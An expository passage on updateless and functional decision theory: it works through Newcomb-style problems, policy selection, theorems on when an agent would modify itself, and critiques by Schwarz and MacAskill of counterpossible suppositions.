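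Defenders reply that the payment is part of the best policy. Before the toss, causal and evidential agents would also have wanted to commit to paying, because being bound to pay would have been worth 5,050 − 100 = $4,950 to them. Once they see heads, they no longer want to do what they would have committed to, which LessWrong calls dynamic inconsistency. An updateless agent acts as if she had made every commitment she would have wanted to make, so she doesn't have to think of them all in advance. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian concern for all of one's possible selves, in which the self who sees heads gives up a little so that the self who sees tails can gain a lot.

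Whether a causal agent would commit to paying depends on when she is asked. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning her and running a simulation. Before the scan, she would agree to pay because her commitment would influence the simulation. After the scan it no longer could, so she would refuse, even if she did not yet know how the coin had landed. An evidential agent would agree at any time before learning the result, as long as she thought her decision was good evidence about the simulation's decision.

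This reply explains why an agent would want to be the kind of agent who pays, but it doesn't show that someone who never made a commitment should pay now. Causal theorists draw the same distinction between disposition and act in Newcomb's problem. The disagreement is about whether an agent should rank acts by her prior or by her current beliefs, and each side's figures are correct by its own standard. The example does establish that an updateful agent, unlike an updateless one, has a reason to pay for commitments or to rewrite herself.

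An agent who updates can also justify paying. If Omega simulates the agent seeing heads, she might wonder whether she is the simulation. Suppose she assigns this a probability of 0.5 and cares about the money her real self receives. Paying then costs her $100 with probability 0.5 and brings $10,000 with probability 0.5, so even a causal agent would pay. This argument works only if the prediction involves something whose experience is just like hers.

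#### How much the agent should keep from her prior

An updateless agent who sees a lot of evidence about the coin may or may not act on it. To show what this depends on, Demski and colleagues describe a variant with a biased coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Omega asks for $10 if that toss lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

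Suppose the agent sees ten demonstration tosses, all heads. The prior probability of this is 1/11, and the probability that the next toss will also be heads is then 11/12. Deciding to pay after this evidence has a prior expected cost of 1/11 × 11/12 × $10, or about $0.83. The benefit depends on what Omega predicts:

- If Omega considers only what she would do after the tosses she actually saw, her decision brings in $100 only when ten heads are followed by tails. That is worth 1/11 × 1/12 × $100, or about $0.76, so she refuses.
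- If Omega instead pays with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, across all the demonstrations she might have seen, her decision raises that probability by 1/11 whenever the final toss is tails. That is worth 1/11 × 1/2 × $100, or about $4.55, so she pays.

In the first case, she acts as though she had updated on the demonstration, because Omega takes the same evidence into account when making its prediction. In the second, she treats the coin as if it were fair, even though she has good reason to think it isn't.

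The quality of the prior therefore matters, because an agent with a poor prior will keep using it to score policies. Under a sensible prior, though, policies that respond to evidence will score well. The problem is worse for an agent who is also uncertain about mathematics, since her earliest beliefs, from before she has had time to think, may be close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act as if she had updated whenever that is advantageous, but they don't yet know how to achieve this. Dai has become less confident in the updateless approach. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai is unsure whether it is "even on the right track" and suggests that its main lesson may be how many open problems decision theory has.

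### Why choosing one action at a time can fail

UDT 1.0 fills in the policy table one row at a time, so it can choose a bad combination when rows affect each other's value.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which an experimenter asks an agent to press either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells her that this is the second time, and asks again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. She knows these rules throughout.

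She should obviously press green twice. But the two requests are different observations, "first time" and "second time", so UDT 1.0 considers them separately. Let q be her prior probability that her other choice is green, and suppose she thinks it doesn't depend on this one. Then

```
E(V | green)  =  10q
E(V | red)    =  5(1 − q)
```

and red has the higher score whenever q is below 1/3. If she starts out 80% confident that her other choice will be red, she presses red on both occasions and gets $5. Her expectation turns out to be correct, so the experiment gives her no reason to revise it.

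The failure depends on the prior. If she were certain that her two choices would match, green would score 10 and red 5. If the experimenter hadn't told her which request it was, she would observe the same thing both times, the table would have a single row, and she would press green. But the formula doesn't require an agent to believe that her answers to different observations will match.

A similar example on LessWrong involves no memory loss. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers her $10 or $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and give her nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.0 can choose the $10, and the threshold is again 1/3.

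#### Two numbered copies

An agent who believed that her choices would match would solve both of those problems. In 2010, Dai published a problem in which that belief doesn't help. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

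Copy 1 has to work out what its answer implies about copy 2's. One possibility is that if copy 1 answers A, copy 2 also answers A. By symmetry, if copy 1 answers B, so does copy 2, and both answers are then worth nothing.

Now suppose the answers always differ, so that A from copy 1 implies B from copy 2, and B implies A. Either answer is then worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same program and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and each copy gets nothing instead of the $10 it expected.

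An agent following UDT 1.0 could still succeed with a less symmetrical prior. If it were already confident that copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, each copy would do best to answer as expected. But nothing in the problem favours that belief over the reverse, and the formula doesn't supply it. Dai concluded that an agent can't always coordinate with itself just by considering how its separate choices are correlated.

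### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once and then looks up the relevant row:

```
UDT 1.1:   π*  =  argmax  E(V | the agent's policy is π)
                  π ∈ Π

action on seeing x:   π*(x)
```

Π is the set of all policies. Both problems have four:

| Policy | Two buttons (first time, second time) | Numbered copies (copy 1, copy 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both | green, green: $10 | A, A: $0 |
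| Same answer to both | red, red: $5 | B, B: $0 |
| Different answers | green, red: $0 | A, B: $10 each |
| Different answers | red, green: $0 | B, A: $10 each |

In the button problem, the agent chooses "green, green". The probability q drops out because each policy specifies both presses. In the other problem, "A, B" and "B, A" are tied, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Since the copies run the same program, they break the tie the same way. Both select "A, B", so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents with different programs or preferences, who may list the policies in different orders or disagree about which is best.

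The agent chooses its policy without using the observation. In McAllister's version, the mathematical intuition takes a function f from inputs to outputs instead of an input and an output, so M(X, Y, E) becomes M(f, E). The agent can do the whole calculation before it receives any input. If it remembers the best function, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

In practice there are usually far too many policies to compare. An agent with two possible actions and n possible observations has 2ⁿ policies, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 observations. UDT 1.0, by contrast, compares only two actions for the observation it receives.

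#### A mismatch in the published formula

riceissa quotes Hintze's 2014 formula for UDT 1.1:

```
UDT(s)  =  argmax  Σ  U(o) · P( "UDT := f : s ↦ a" □→ o )
              f    o
```

Here f ranges over functions from sense data s to actions a. This formula is updateless because it lacks the "| s" that ends Hintze's formula for timeless decision theory.

As a reader pointed out in the comments, the two sides of the equation are different kinds of thing. Hintze defines a decision procedure as something that takes sense data and outputs an action, so UDT(s) on the left should be an action. But the argmax on the right is over functions, so it returns a policy. In the button problem, the left side would be "green" and the right side would be "green the first time and green the second time".

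riceissa agreed that this was probably an error, and traced it to the question of whether the procedure needs s in order to choose a policy. If it doesn't, which riceissa thinks more likely, the right-hand side defines the policy itself, and the agent gets its action by applying that policy to s. This is why the formula for UDT 1.1 above has two lines. The first finds π* without mentioning x, and the second gives the action π*(x).

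#### Version 2

Dai proposed a further version, UDT2, on a private mailing list in 2011, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, and described it publicly in 2014. In UDT2, the agent S pauses its mathematical reasoning from time to time to choose a program to become. It considers statements of the form "on input x, S becomes the program T at time t", picks the program T with the highest expected utility, and returns T(x). One option is to keep thinking and consider the choice again later.

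This can solve the problem of the numbered copies even though each copy has already seen its number. By symmetry, if copy 1 turns into T, so does copy 2, but T can give different answers to 1 and 2. Dai did not have a precise formula for UDT2. Nesov thought it was a special case of the first version in which every output has the form "turn into program T at time t".

### When the agent would leave itself unchanged

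An updateless agent should have no reason to rewrite itself if it already acts as though it had made every useful commitment. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this, and found that the two versions of updateless decision theory need different assumptions.

In this model, some actions in a policy are self-modifying, meaning they force particular answers into other rows of the table. Every policy π has an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. To construct it, we replace each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from the outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to work on its own circuits with a soldering iron. We then write into the table the answers that the modification would have forced.

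#### Version 1.1

The theorem for UDT 1.1 requires only Policy Fairness, the assumption that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an agent's expected utility depends on what it does, not on how it came to do it.

Any self-modifying policy π has the same effective policy as eff(π), so by fairness the two have the same expected utility. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, the agent can always do as well as π without modifying itself. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

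Fairness provides the equality that the proof depends on, so the theorem fails without it. For example, if someone paid $1,000 to any agent that had altered its own circuits, and nothing to one that had only pretended to, an agent following UDT 1.1 might well alter its circuits.

Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do. A realistic agent would have to trust later decisions that it can't yet predict, but this agent never has to. The researchers therefore turn to UDT 1.0, in which the agent makes each choice only when the observation arrives.

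#### Version 1.0

A UDT 1.0 agent can prefer to modify herself even in a fair problem, as the button problem shows. If q is 0.2, pressing green scores 2 and pressing red scores 4. Suppose the agent has a third option on the first occasion, which is to press green and also rewire herself to press green the second time. This option scores 10, so she strictly prefers it.

The second assumption, Policy Coordination, rules out such cases. It applies to any policy π that is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, and requires that each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately:

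```
if     E(V | the policy is π)  ≥  E(V | the policy is π*)
then   E(V | π*(x) = π(x))     ≥  E(V | π*(x) = π*(x))     for every x
```

(On the right of the last line, the second π*(x) stands for the particular action that the policy contains.) The button problem violates this. "Green, green" is worth $10 and "red, red" only $5, but when the colors are considered separately, green scores 2 and red scores 4.

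The proof uses both assumptions and proceeds by contradiction. Suppose that on seeing x, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action, π*(x), to every action that leaves it unchanged. By fairness, eff(π*) is exactly as good overall as π*, so by coordination, the action that eff(π*) prescribes for x must score at least as high as π*(x). But eff(π*) prescribes only actions that leave the agent unchanged, which contradicts the supposition.

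Fairness implies that the unmodified policy, taken as a whole, is as good as the modified one, and coordination extends that conclusion to the single actions that UDT 1.0 compares. Demski and colleagues think the argument relies too heavily on coordination, because coordination comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, when the aim was to explain why it should.

#### Trusting a choice it can't yet predict

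A third theorem, also about UDT 1.0, replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. It covers only modifications that force one answer in one other row, the row for observation y, and don't trigger any further modification. The proof shows in four steps that the agent can't do better by modifying itself than by taking the best action that leaves it unchanged.

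1. A finer version of fairness makes the self-modifying action worth the same as pretending to modify itself, on the supposition that its answer to y is already the one the modification would force. This can't be worth more than the best pair of actions for x and y.
2. The agent may not know which pair is best. An assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to value "I will answer y with the action from the best pair, whatever that is" at least as highly as the best pair itself.
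3. Action Coordination requires the agent to be certain that the action it would choose for y on its own is the one from the best pair.
4. The agent is also certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to choose that action for y. Supposing it adds nothing, and what remains is the ordinary score of its best unmodified action for x.

This agent can trust its later choice without knowing what the choice will be. But the second step is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The third step still excludes the button problem, because an agent with q below 1/3 chooses red on its own, while the best pair is green and green.

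## How functional decision theory intervenes on the output of the decision function

An agent following functional decision theory asks nearly the same question as one following UDT 1.0: how much utility should she expect if her decision procedure answers the observation x with the action a? Under UDT 1.0, she conditions on that answer. Under functional decision theory, she intervenes on it, using the do operation from causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the formula as their equation (4):

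```
FDT(P, G, x)  =  argmax  E(V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ))
                  a ∈ A
```

P is the agent's probability distribution before the observation. G is a graph of both logical and causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as given because nobody has a general method for constructing one. To score an action, the agent sets the variable after "do" to that action and recomputes the variables downstream of it, as in the causal formula.

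On the left side of the equation, "FDT(P, G, x)" is the action that the procedure returns, while on the right it names a variable in the agent's model. Yudkowsky and Soares mark the difference by underlining P, G and x on the right. The value of an underlined letter is written into the variable's name, so if x is 3, Z followed by an underlined x names the variable Z3. An agent who has seen a full box therefore sets a variable whose name contains "full" and a description of her own beliefs and graph.

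The functional agent needs a variable for the output of her decision function because the do operation can only set variables in the graph. In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from ACT to PREDICTION, so setting ACT never changes the prediction. The functional agent's model also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One might represent 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another represents what FDT returns on her inputs, and has arrows to ACT and to anything else that depends on that output.

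The model can contain a variable whose name describes the model, although this looks circular. As in timeless decision theory, the agent doesn't need to know her output to reason about it. The description also fits inside the model, because Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result about computable functions, shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers use the same technique to write programs that print their own source code.

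### Where the observation goes

Here are the causal and functional formulas together:

```
causal:      argmax  E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
functional:  argmax  E(V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ))
```

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize the difference between functional and causal decision theory with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The functional agent sets the variable for the output of her decision procedure, whereas the causal agent sets the variable for her physical action.

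The formulas also differ in where x appears. The causal formula uses x as a condition, while the functional formula includes it in the name of the variable. If the agents had seen y instead, the causal agent would have conditioned on OBS = y and discarded a different set of cases, but the functional agent would have set FDT(P, G, y) without discarding any.

An FDT agent's observations can still affect her action. In the exam example, the student's model has one variable for his answer to "closed-book" and another for his answer to "open-book", and the announcement determines which controls ACT. He makes the same choice as he would have by conditioning, as with the urn under UDT 1.0.

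The variable's name also includes P, and Yudkowsky and Soares use this in their treatment of the smoking lesion. In their version, the lesion changes what the agent values, which they count as part of P. People with and without the lesion therefore run FDT on different inputs, and the model needs a variable for each. Suppose the agent has the lesion and so values smoking at 1,000, but can't tell this by introspection. Survival is worth 1,000,000, and its probability is 0.01 with the lesion and 0.99 without it. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q her probability that FDT would return "smoke" for someone without it. Setting her own variable gives:

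```
EU(smoke)    =  p × (10,000 + 1,000)  +  (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)
EU(refrain)  =  p × 10,000            +  (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)
```

Neither supposition changes p, so she smokes. The advantage of smoking is 1,000p instead of the causal agent's 1,000, because the variable she sets controls her act only if she has the lesion.

### Subjunctive dependence

The arrows leading out of the output variable represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function.

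The calculators on Mars and Venus are an example of subjunctive dependence, which doesn't require a shared physical cause. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe would give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even if their makers had discovered arithmetic independently. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because a different output would have led her to write something different. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

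Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. The calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green calculator instead of the pink one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

A functional agent lets everything that subjunctively depends on her output change with it, and holds the rest fixed. She can therefore choose an act that a causal agent considers worse in every state. Levinstein and Soares give an example based on Death in Damascus, in which the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth 1,000 and the climb lowers utility by 1,001, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth 1,501.

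| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

A causal agent holds Death's location fixed, and both cities are better than Olympus in every column of the payoff table. A functional agent supposes that Death will be wherever her output sends her, because Death predicts perfectly. She scores each city at 0 and Olympus at 500, so she climbs Olympus.

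#### Which predictions depend on the output

Some predictions don't depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Levinstein and Soares say that a blue-eyed agent using functional decision theory should then take both boxes, because a different output wouldn't have changed her eye colour.

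William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that most ways of predicting people rely on statistical patterns. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though recommending one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory. The versions of the problem that Neal considers feasible also rely on statistical patterns, and Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

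Levinstein and Soares say that the entry in a reliable appointment book depends on the agent's output, even if Death just looks up her location there instead of simulating her. But the eye-colour predictor could be equally reliable, so reliability can't be the reason for the dependence. The reason must be that the entry would have been different if her output had been, and the story doesn't explain how the book came to meet this condition.

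MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a system computes. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one shows none. It could be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sums in a notation where the minus sign means "positive".

This example alone is a weak objection, because the foreign display depends on the sum on either reading, and a graph needs only that dependence. But MacAskill expects the problem to recur for any account of dependence, because one can map the states of a physical process onto many different computations. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one such mapping, supposing a different output might mean supposing a different economy too. A functional decision theorist needs a reason to exclude such mappings.

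### The transparent Newcomb problem

Newcomb's problem involves no observation, so it shows only the effect of changing the variable. Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect of moving x with a version that has two transparent boxes, which they credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor is still 99% accurate, and she fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full.

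The problem needs the words "on seeing it full" to be consistent. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent who takes one box if box B is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor had to predict whether this agent would take one box, she would always be wrong. If she predicted one box, she would fill box B, and the agent would take both. If she predicted two, she would leave it empty, and the agent would take one. Predicting only what the agent would do on seeing a full box avoids this, because what the agent does with an empty box can't make that prediction wrong.

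The functional agent's graph has a variable for her answer to each observation:

```
FDT(P, G, full)   →  PREDICTION  →  BOX B  →  ACT
ACCURATE          →  PREDICTION
FDT(P, G, full)   →  ACT
FDT(P, G, empty)  →  ACT
```

ACT and BOX B together determine V. If box B is full, the "full" variable controls ACT, and if it is empty, the "empty" variable does.

Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. She sets the "full" variable to each option in turn:

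| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor is right (0.99) | Predictor is wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Full, takes only B: $1,000,000 | Empty, takes both: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Empty, takes both: $1,000 | Full, takes both: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

So she takes only box B and leaves the $1,000. These are the scores from Parfit's hitchhiker with 1,001,000 added to each.

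The table assumes that she takes both boxes when box B is empty. That is her best choice, because the "empty" variable has no arrow to PREDICTION and taking both gains her $1,000. But her choice on seeing a full box doesn't depend on this assumption. If she takes both boxes with probability q when box B is empty, the two scores are 990,000 + 10q and 10,010 + 990q, and the first is higher for every q.

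When Yudkowsky and Soares write out this calculation, they print OBS = full after the intervention. This appears to be a slip, since equation (4) has no such condition and their figures don't use it. Including it would reverse the result. The agent would keep only the cases where box B is full, and would be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. Causal and evidential agents do make that comparison:

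```
E(V | do(ACT = only B), OBS = full)  =  E(V | ACT = only B, OBS = full)  =  $1,000,000
E(V | do(ACT = both), OBS = full)    =  E(V | ACT = both, OBS = full)    =  $1,001,000
```

They take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so they rarely find box B full.

The functional agent believes that the box in front of her is full. But when she supposes that her procedure returns "both" on seeing a full box, she supposes something that would probably have led the predictor to leave it empty. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report later published as a blog post, Schwarz points out that an agent may therefore score an act by cases in which she doesn't perform it. In a blackmail problem, for example, refusing to pay scores well because of the cases where no demand arrives and she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that the theory should be stated as supposing an output,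 not an act.

Equation (4) allows for such cases because V depends on what the agent actually does. Levinstein and Soares's formula is less suitable because it assumes that the agent performs the act. It multiplies the probability of each state, given the supposed output, by the utility of performing the act in that state.

### Whether to leave the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think taking both boxes is rational here. They reply that some philosophers who share this view would also pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure, so intuitions about these cases may depend on how the story is told.

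Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that functional agents almost always find box B full and leave with a million dollars, while causal and evidential agents almost always find it empty. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for fear that following it would leave the children worse off.

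They also argue from commitment, as defenders of paying in counterfactual mugging do. Causal and evidential agents who knew about the problem in advance would bind themselves to leave the $1,000, which would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that an agent can rationally want to bind herself to an act that would later be irrational.

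A third argument is that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold here, just as she would pay not to look inside the opaque box, although economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something. A functional agent gains nothing from the blindfold, since she would take only box B with or without it.

The obvious reply is that an agent who can see the million knowingly gives up $1,000. Schwarz observes that anyone in her position does better by following causal decision theory. The argument from results also depends on how often each kind of agent gets to be in that position. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime should take this into account, but denies that it determines which choice is rational. MacAskill states the reply as a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state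 she is in and what each act would pay should choose the act that pays most.

MacAskill's Bomb problem makes the consequences of violating this principle more severe. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand one.

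Suppose the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. If an agent who follows functional decision theory outputs "left", there is a bomb only when the predictor errs, so her expected loss is the disvalue of death divided by 10²⁴. If she outputs "right", she loses $100. She therefore takes the left-hand box and burns to death, unless death is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars, in which case she takes the right-hand box.

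Yudkowsky and Soares accept losses of this kind. In their mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer starts a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009, the functional scores are:

```
EU(pay)     =  −1,000
EU(refuse)  =  0.0009 × (−1,000,000)  =  −900
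```

So the functional agent refuses, even after she has received the demand and knows that the prediction was wrong. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.001, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay at 0.011%, but they presumably mean 0.11%. Schwarz considers such refusals insane, because by then "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

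The argument from results also needs a restriction, because any theory does badly if someone punishes the agents who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that functional agents do best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness.

Schwarz's Procreation problem shows why a definition matters. A man who follows functional decision theory is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Suppose his life is worth 10 without children and 4 with them, and never having existed is worth 0. If his father's choice is sure to match his output, "have children" scores 4 and "don't" scores 0, so he has children. A causal agent with the same father would decline and have the better life. Yudkowsky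 and Soares could call the problem unfair because it depends on what another person did, but that person used the same function, which they treat in the twin prisoner's dilemma as a reason to take the other person's choice into account.

### Choosing a policy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a policy instead of a single action. They describe it without printing a formula, but in the style of equation (4) it would be:

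```
π*  =  argmax  E(V | do( FDT(P, G, –) = π ))
        π ∈ Π

action on seeing x:   π*(x)
```

The dash marks an empty place for the observation. The agent sets her answers to every observation at once and then looks up the one for x, as in UDT 1.1. The transparent Newcomb problem has four policies:

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
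| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best policy contains the same two answers that equation (4) gives when the agent works them out separately. Yudkowsky and Soares use the simpler formula because they believe the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

The problem of the two numbered copies is one of these. Copy 1 sets FDT(P, G, 1) and copy 2 sets FDT(P, G, 2), and equation (4) doesn't ensure that they choose different letters. But the button problem, in which an experimenter erases the agent's memory between two requests, suggests that a single agent can face the same difficulty. If her graph has no arrow between her answers to "first time" and "second time", setting one leaves the other at its prior probability. She can then press red twice for $5 instead of green twice for $10, as she could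 under UDT 1.0.

### Intervening on the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues give the policy a node of its own. In their "mechanised" graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of ACT is the agent's decision rule. If we call that node RULE, they score options by:

```
E(V | do(RULE = π))
```

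In Newcomb's problem, RULE has an arrow to ACT and another to the mechanism that produces the prediction, so setting RULE changes both the act and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues describe functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes. The agent chooses a rule without conditioning on her observation, and she uses a graph of logical dependence in which her rule and her twin's rule change together.

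The transparent Newcomb problem requires only the first change. The predictor bases her forecast on the agent's rule, so the rule physically influences the forecast. A causal agent who chose a rule without conditioning on the full box would also leave the $1,000. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, this agent would still defect unless her graph included logical dependencies.

In equation (4), the agent sets her answer to the one observation she has made, whereas in MacDermott and colleagues' restatement she sets the whole rule. They describe this as a simplification, and it brings their formula closer to the policy version. They also warn against confusing the choice of a single answer with updating. In equation (4), x identifies the answer the agent is choosing but doesn't remove any cases from P.

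The node is also defined differently. Equation (4) uses a particular function, FDT, with the agent's own P and G as inputs. RULE is whatever rule she follows, so its name needn't contain a description of the model. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose a, so this supposition doesn't contradict mathematics, as long as she doesn't also hold fixed that she follows functional decision theory. She can't infer from it alone whether her twin would be that kind of agent too. MacDermott and colleagues still need the logical graph for that.

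## What it means to suppose that a fixed program returns something else

In equation (4), the agent sets the output of her decision function to each action in turn. But a fixed function has only one output for any given inputs. If hers is "take only box B", then "it returns 'take both'" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". A functional agent therefore has to suppose something impossible, while causal decision theorists suppose things that didn't happen but could have. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible.

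Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, explains in a comment on riceissa's post why the agent can't skip such cases. If the agent is going to choose A over B, a close enough look at its source code would show that "the agent chooses B" is inconsistent, but the agent has to work out how good B would be to reject it.

### Why conditioning and deduction fail

To condition on 6288 + 1048 = 7337, we would divide by its probability. An ordinary probability distribution gives every mathematical falsehood a probability of zero, so the result is undefined. The same happens with an act that an evidential agent is certain she won't perform, but she could have been uncertain about her act without violating the standard laws of probability, which require certainty about sums.

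We could instead add the false equation to arithmetic as a premise and see what follows:

```
6288 + 1048  =  7337         (supposed)
6288 + 1048  =  7336         (by arithmetic)
          0  =  1            (subtracting 7336 from both values)
          0  =  1,000,000    (multiplying by 1,000,000)
```

If a fixed program returns one output, supposing that it returns a different one creates a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, a rule known as the principle of explosion, so it would follow that an empty box contains a million dollars.

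Schwarz notes that mathematicians seem to accept that anything follows from an impossible supposition. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If a functional agent reasoned this way about its output, the supposition that FDT recommended taking both boxes would imply that box B was empty, that it held a million, and that it contained a round square.

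A usable supposition therefore has to block some deductions, and Schwarz points out a problem with this. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since she has to add up her payoffs. But arithmetic entails what her function really returns, so under the supposition she is certain of the axioms and also of something they rule out. Her revised beliefs then violate the laws of probability. This casts doubt on the claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers functional decision theory, because the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent with coherent probabilities.

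Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent following functional decision theory also doesn't need to reason about all false mathematics. She only needs to know how a prediction of her would change if her output did, and people are fairly good at judging that. The comparison with mathematicians suits an agent who is still deliberating, but it helps less once she knows what she will conclude, because she then knows which supposition is false.

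The agent could instead ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, f, which involves no impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this variant because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts d, the function the agent actually uses. If she imagines using f while the predictor still models d, the prediction doesn't change. For the prediction to change, she has to imagine that d behaves like f, which is the impossible supposition again.

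This argument, like Schwarz's suggestion that the agent suppose she is a different kind of agent, works better for a twin than for a predictor. If the agent had used f all along, the predictor would have examined f.

### An undefined operator and a graph

Before they arrive at equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares write the theory with an operator called "true":

```
FDT*(P, x)  =  argmax  E(V | true( FDT(P, x) = a ))
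                a ∈ A
```

The operator takes a logical sentence and changes P to represent a scenario in which the sentence is true. For example,

```
P( the Tokyo calculator shows 7337 | true(6288 + 1048 = 7337) )
```

should be close to 1 if the calculator is reliable. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that it isn't clear how to define the operator in general, so it only names the operation the theory needs. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, a tutorial on an explanatory website, uses a small triangle for the same operation and calls the theory "formally incomplete" because nobody has fully specified it. According to the tutorial, complete versions exist only for special cases, one based on graphs and the other on proofs.

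Equation (4) is the version based on graphs. It replaces "true" with Pearl's do operation and requires a graph G as an input. Here is such a graph for the sum:

```
6288 + 1048  →  display in Paris  →  scribe's note
6288 + 1048  →  display in Tokyo
```

When the agent sets the sum to 7337, both displays and the scribe's note change, and everything else stays the same. She never derives 0 = 1, because she follows the arrows in her graph instead of deducing what the false sum logically implies.

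The difficulty is now drawing the graph. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, arithmetic couldn't tell us what 1048 + 6288 or 6289 + 1048 would be, because every answer conflicts with some truth of arithmetic. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which this sum is different. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he imagines a world with no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. A functional decision theorist would draw no arrow from the sum to the laws of nature, but needs a better reason for omitting it than that doing so gives the desired answer. MacAskill argues that without an account of these suppositions, functional decision theory is more a "promissory note" than a new theory.

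Schwarz asks a similar question about the decision function. Suppose it returns one act in the agent's present problem and another act in a different problem. When the agent supposes a different output in the present problem, does the output in the other problem stay the same? If it changes, the theory will sometimes recommend an act in the present problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other problem. Equation (4) has a separate variable for each input, but G determines whether there are arrows between those variables.

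#### What it would take to construct the graph

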